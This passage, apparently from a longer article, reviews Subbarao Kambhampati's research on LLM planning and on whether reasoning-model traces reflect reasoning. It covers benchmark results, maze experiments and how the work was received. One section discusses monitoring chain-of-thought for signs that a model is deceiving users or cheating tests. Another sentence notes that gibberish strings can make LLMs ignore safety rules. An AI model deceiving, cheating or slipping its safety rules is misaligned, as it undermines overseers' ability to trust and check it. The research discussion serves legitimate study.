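Disguising the problems now makes much less difference. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, R1's score fell from 157 to 93 and GPT-5's from 205 to 152, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell only from 245 to 231, almost level with the best planner. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on Blocksworld with random names, solving 28 of 45 problems instead of 21. But it wrote substantially more reasoning text on disguised problems, so the familiar words had reduced the amount of reasoning it needed.

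Models can also now write correct plans much longer than 20 to 40 steps. R1 more than doubled o1-preview's score on the group's long problems, and the 2025 models produced several correct plans of over 500 steps in tests by Corrêa and colleagues. They still fail on very large problems, but LAMA fails on many of those too. LAMA solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, and GPT-5 solved 21.

Reasoning models now cost less to run on planning problems, though a planner is still far cheaper. The 2025 experiment used 720 prompts and cost about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for R1, or about $14 and $1.30 per 100 problems. With o1-preview, 100 problems had cost $42, and most of the 2025 problems were much bigger than those. The planner LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more on graphics processors.

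Language models still don't guarantee correct plans. When a planner fails, it returns no plan, but a language model may return a wrong one, so Corrêa and colleagues had to check every answer with VAL. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on about a third of the problems.

It is less clear whether models have improved at recognizing unsolvable problems, because Corrêa and colleagues asked only for plans. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, studied a closely related skill. They gave 11 open models 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some asked what an action would do, and others asked what could ever be reached from a given state. They then compared statistical models of the answers. The best fit assumed two separate abilities, with

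P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts each difference into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a model cannot make up for weakness in one ability with strength in the other.

Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which depended mostly on following the effects of actions, but barely improved the second, which depended mostly on judging what can be reached. Keeping explicit files of visited states and dead ends did not generally help. The largest models tested had only 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so frontier models may do better. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that models have improved as much at recognizing when no plan exists as they have at finding plans.

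### How others received it

The Decoder, an AI news site, reported both the "quantum improvement" and the group's warning that it was not robust, and adopted the term "Large Reasoning Model". Other coverage reported Kambhampati's guess about how o1 works. A summary from his university's engineering schools, Fulton Schools' *OpenAI o1 Likely Uses RL over Chains of Thought*, was based on his views but departed from his distinction by using the term "System 2 LLMs" for such systems in its headline. "System 2" is psychologists' name for slow, deliberate thinking.

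Wang and colleagues (2024) at the University of Texas at Austin were testing o1 at the same time. *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* reported that o1-preview solved all of their Blocksworld problems, compared with 60% for o1-mini and 40% for GPT-4. Both o1-mini and GPT-4 often broke the rules. One of o1-preview's plans included an unnecessary step, so it was not the shortest possible. Across six domains, they also found that o1 had trouble generalizing.

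The results changed the mind of eggsyntax, a LessWrong writer who had taken Kambhampati's earlier work seriously. In *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024), eggsyntax wrote that the jump on disguised problems should make people think LLMs capable of general reasoning and expect artificial general intelligence sooner. Eggsyntax's own probability that the current approach, with tools, would get as far as original AI research rose from 65% to 80%. In a footnote, eggsyntax complained about the level of "goalpost-moving" in the group's paper. Eggsyntax conceded in another footnote that o1 used much more computing power per answer than earlier models, but thought this did not matter to whether LLMs could reason at all.

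One commenter found the Mystery Blocksworld result impressive but did not think success on toy problems meant the approach would lead to general intelligence. Some researchers still share the group's pessimism. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues cited the group's work as evidence that even o1-style models cannot plan reliably.

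## Does he think reasoning models reason?

In 2024 Kambhampati's group called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and guessed that it might search through pieces of reasoning text. His account became simpler after DeepSeek described in January 2025 how it had trained R1. He now describes reasoning models as LLMs with more training, and thinks they do something closer to pattern matching than to reasoning.

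### Moving the verifier into training

Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, describe R1's training roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek starts with an LLM that has already learned to predict text, including many worked solutions.
2. The LLM makes several attempts at a question whose answer a program can check. Each attempt is a long run of intermediate tokens followed by an answer.
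3. The program marks the answers and ignores the intermediate tokens.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like the successful attempts, and the process repeats.

They call this "train time LLM-Modulo". The verifier checks answers during training rather than when the model is used, so the trained model answers without it. This makes the model better at guessing, but no longer guarantees that every wrong answer is caught.

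This account explains why reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. It also implies a limit, since a verifier can only reward solutions the model finds. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries and training allows 16 tries, it has about a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999^16) of succeeding at least once. The model has to improve on problems it can sometimes solve before it can learn from longer ones. Kambhampati calls the length of problem it can manage its "inference horizon".

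The new account doesn't require the search that the group had suspected in o1, and it makes their earlier distinction between reasoning models and LLMs less clear. In 2025 the group wrote that R1 has the same architecture as any other LLM and differs only in which text it is likely to produce. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati said, "There is no extra magic." He also described reasoning models with his old term "approximate retrieval", which he placed between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

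However, as with next-word training, knowing what was rewarded doesn't show what the model learned. Rewarding correct answers could strengthen general procedures as well as remembered patterns. Recent models do almost as well on planning problems with random names as on ordinary ones, so what they learned does not depend much on familiar words. Kambhampati can still call that retrieval, but the term no longer predicts failure on renamed problems, as it did for GPT-4.

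### The case against calling the tokens "thoughts"

By March 2025, Kambhampati was questioning whether the intermediate tokens represent true reasoning. The notice for his Iowa State University lecture, *From LLMs To LRMs* (2025), lists this among the misconceptions he would discuss. His group posted *Stop Anthropomorphizing* the next month, and ICML published a revised version in 2026.

In the 2025 text, Kambhampati and colleagues accept that models often answer better when they produce intermediate tokens first. They object to people calling these tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning traces" and then reading them as the reasons for the answer. They call this "quite dangerous" because a plausible-looking trace can make people trust a wrong answer, and because it leads researchers to spend effort on making traces look human. DeepSeek, for example, gave R1 additional training partly to stop it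 from mixing English and Chinese. The argument concerns only the raw tokens, not the summaries that companies such as OpenAI show to users.

One of their examples is R1's "aha moment". DeepSeek was impressed when the model wrote "aha" partway through a problem, as if it had suddenly realized something. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person says "aha" because their mental state has changed, whereas the only change for R1 is one more token in its text. That is a good reason not to take the word at face value. But the network processes all the preceding text at every step, so "aha" might still mark a point where it had detected an error. Only examining the network could show whether it had.

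The ICML version is more careful. It says that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people can interpret, but need not have one. Any such meaning may be a coincidence that arises because the training data contained human explanations. The paper also exempts tool calls, the commands an AI agent sends to other programs, since those programs must be able to interpret them.

### The maze experiments

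R1's traces are hard to check because they can run to dozens of pages of ambiguous English. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, on traces that a program could check. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid.

The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each cell *n* a score

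f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where *g* is the number of steps taken from the start and *h* estimates the number still needed, here by counting the rows and columns between the cell and the goal. It repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score. The trace lists every cell that A* considers or finishes exploring, along with the two numbers. A checking program replays the list and rejects the whole trace if it finds any illegal step.

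The group trained some models on 500,000 mazes with their correct traces and solutions. For other models, it shuffled the traces, so that each maze came with the correct solution but the trace of a search through a different maze. One set of training mazes, generated by Wilson's algorithm, had corridors without loops. The other had walls placed at random. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each kind that the models solved.

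| Training | Wilson mazes | Other loop-free mazes (depth-first) | Open caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on traces helped enormously, even when the traces came from different mazes. Models trained on these swapped traces never produced a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they usually did as well as models trained on correct traces, or better. They must have found the path by some means other than the search their traces appeared to describe.

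Valmeekam and colleagues then gave the models reinforcement learning on 10,000 more mazes, rewarding only correct solutions. The Wilson model trained on swapped traces rose to 99.5% on Wilson mazes, but its traces remained invalid. The random-wall model trained on correct traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on random-wall mazes, while the share of its correct solutions that came with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Reinforcement learning can improve answers while making valid traces less common, though the traces did not get worse in the Wilson model trained on correct ones.

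The evidence that correct traces and correct solutions are only loosely connected is weaker for models trained only on correct traces. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the Wilson model's correct solutions came with fully valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a reliable connection would give 100%, but that is a strict standard. In a separate test with longer searches than any in training, the figure fell to 51.8%. Those traces contain hundreds of operations, so a model could get more than 99% of the operations right and still produce an invalid trace about half the time.

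Another result suggests that the content of a trace can matter. When the group swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set, the model did worse than with all correct or all swapped traces. The group concluded that consistency matters more than meaning. But a model may learn to use traces when they are reliably correct and ignore them when they aren't, which would make a mixture the hardest to learn from.

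### Does a longer trace mean harder thinking?

The group also used the mazes to test whether models write more on harder problems. The Wilson model attempted 100 grids with only open space between the start and the goal, and solved just five. On many of the others, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that trace length is "largely agnostic" to difficulty and depends more on how unfamiliar the problem is. Their results support the claim about unfamiliarity better than the claim about difficulty. On Wilson mazes, which were familiar to the model, its trace lengths gave almost the same ranking of the problems as A* did (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect), but on random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02. The same model had solved none of the open caves, so its trouble with empty grids may mostly be due to its narrow training.

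DeepSeek had presented R1's lengthening traces during training as a sign that it was learning to reason. Kambhampati's group suggests instead that the training method itself rewards length, because it divides the reward or penalty for the final answer equally among all the tokens. If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, each token loses 0.001 points in an attempt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.0001 in one of 10,000. Training therefore discourages each token of a long failure less strongly. The same division dilutes the reward for long successes, so the push towards length should be greatest on problems the model often gets wrong. Longer traces alone are therefore poor evidence of better reasoning, but this doesn't show that the extra text was useless.

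Others have defended a link between length and effort. De Varda and colleagues argued in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 that thinking takes similar effort for reasoning models and people. Vankov and colleagues replied in the same journal that such correlations do not show that models and people reason alike.

### Tokens as an addition to the prompt

If the tokens are not a record of reasoning, Kambhampati needs another explanation of why they help. He suggests that they work as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *PA* that makes a correct answer more likely:

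P(correct answer | T + PA) > P(correct answer | T).

A reasoning model has learned to write this text for itself. The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to people, and some strings that look like gibberish are known to make LLMs ignore their safety rules. Kambhampati, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared writing the text to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, when the exact words hardly matter. His group proposes training a second model to find the most helpful additions, whether or not people can read them.

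The formula is also compatible with reasoning, because a correct step-by-step derivation would make the right answer more likely. Prompt augmentation is therefore more a description than a rival theory, and it leaves open whether the models reason. It is a useful reminder that a trace can help without being a derivation, but it doesn't specify which text will help or why.

*State over Tokens*, by Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, describes the tokens more specifically, as a place where the model stores the state of its computation between steps. On that view, the text can help the model compute its answer and still mislead a person who reads it as an explanation.

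### Do the results apply to larger models?

The maze experiments show that traces can improve answers without being correct, but not that R1 or a newer model ignores the content of its traces. A model trained on swapped traces has to find the answer some other way, because its traces contain nothing about the problem. Frontier models first learn from a vast amount of human writing in which the steps usually bear on the conclusion, so they have more opportunity to learn to use such steps. Some calculations may also be too long for a model to finish without writing down intermediate results.

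Kambhampati and colleagues compare their small models to the fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other animals. They argue that if a training method can teach a model to produce meaningful traces in English, it should also be able to teach one to produce meaningful A* traces. This is plausible for the training method, but they overlook the difference in what the models have already learned. The maze models started from random weights and were trained only on mazes.

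The group has some evidence from models that already knew language. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and got broadly similar results with correct and swapped traces. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati ran a similar experiment on question answering, breaking each question into smaller ones that a program could check. A model fine-tuned on correct traces often gave the right answer after an incorrect trace, and one fine-tuned on incorrect traces answered even more accurately than the first. These studies make it less likely that the maze result is peculiar to tiny models. But they show what deliberate training on bad traces can do, not how a frontier model uses the traces it develops itself.

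A 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, addresses that question more directly. According to Quanta Magazine, it found that 30% to 60% of the steps in the traces of leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. This is a good reason not to treat a trace as a full explanation, but it also suggests that many of the other steps did affect the answer.

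### Can people learn anything from the traces?

Tomek Korbak and a large group of co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, argued in July 2025 that readable traces are a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. If a model writes about deceiving its users or cheating on a test, someone monitoring the trace may catch it. Monitoring can be useful even if the traces are incomplete.

Kambhampati's group replies that even these proponents of monitoring reasoning traces call the opportunity to do so fragile, and that nobody has a theory linking what the tokens mean to the final answer. The apparent link could be a leftover from human writing, so the group thinks it unwise to rely on traces for monitoring in safety-critical settings. It would rather have an independent party verify the model's answers and decisions.

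The group is right that a harmless-looking trace cannot prove a model safe. But a monitor can benefit from a warning sign that is only sometimes reliable, as a doctor can from an imperfect test. Independent verification is hardest where no program can check whether a decision was good, and more evidence would be most valuable there.

The group's concern about ordinary users is easier to support. In a 2026 user study, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati found that showing people the traces raised their trust in wrong answers. This would be a problem even if the traces were accurate, because bad reasoning can be persuasive. Most leading companies already hide the raw tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues say these companies are in effect following their advice, though the companies say they do it to protect their technology.

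### How others received it

The Decoder's *Wait a minute! Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs* reported the position paper's warning and its comparison of such interpretations to "cargo cult" thinking. The subject drew much wider attention in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which found that reasoning models suffered "complete accuracy collapse" once puzzles became hard enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, it takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 255 for eight discs. Claude solved seven discs less than 80% of the time and almost never solved eight. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help.

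The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, wrote that Kambhampati was perhaps the first to show this kind of failure in a reasoning model, and joked that Apple had "Subbarao (Rao) Kambhampati'd" LLMs. 9to5Mac also named him among the earlier critics. Kambhampati's comment was milder than Marcus's headline. He told Marcus that the models' failure to learn a single algorithm reliably was "not a complete deal killer on their use", and that the models were learning to approximate algorithms over increasing lengths.

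Apple's paper drew several rebuttals, according to Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025). An anonymous user on X pointed out that many people also fail at eight discs, which Marcus accepted as a weakness in the argument. Sébastien Bubeck, who had given the "Sparks of AGI" talk and now works at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were wrong. He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have it. Kambhampati thought Apple had found the reasoning models' inference horizon, and still doubted that such models usually learn the underlying algorithm.

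In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. When Quanta asked Kambhampati about it, he said, "We are in wondrous times". He said one reason the best systems work is that ordinary software often guides them and checks their output. Quanta gave the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses the proof checker Lean.

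That explanation fits systems with a proof checker, but Bubeck rejected it for the unit distance proof. He said the model was "reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason. Kambhampati attributes the results of models working alone to their training. In his view, they have absorbed enough examples of good steps to stitch together a plausible result, which someone can then verify. The model could not have retrieved a finished proof of an open problem, so the stitching must have produced a new and valid argument. It is unclear what more a model would have to do for Kambhampati to call it reasoning.

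He denied being hostile to the technology, telling Quanta that he only sounds negative "because everybody else is way too positive". Every researcher the magazine interviewed acknowledged that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not apply to the newest ones. In the 2026 podcast interview *Reasoning Models and Planning*, Kambhampati discussed why intermediate tokens help the model more than the reader. That July, he gave an invited talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a planning workshop at ICML.
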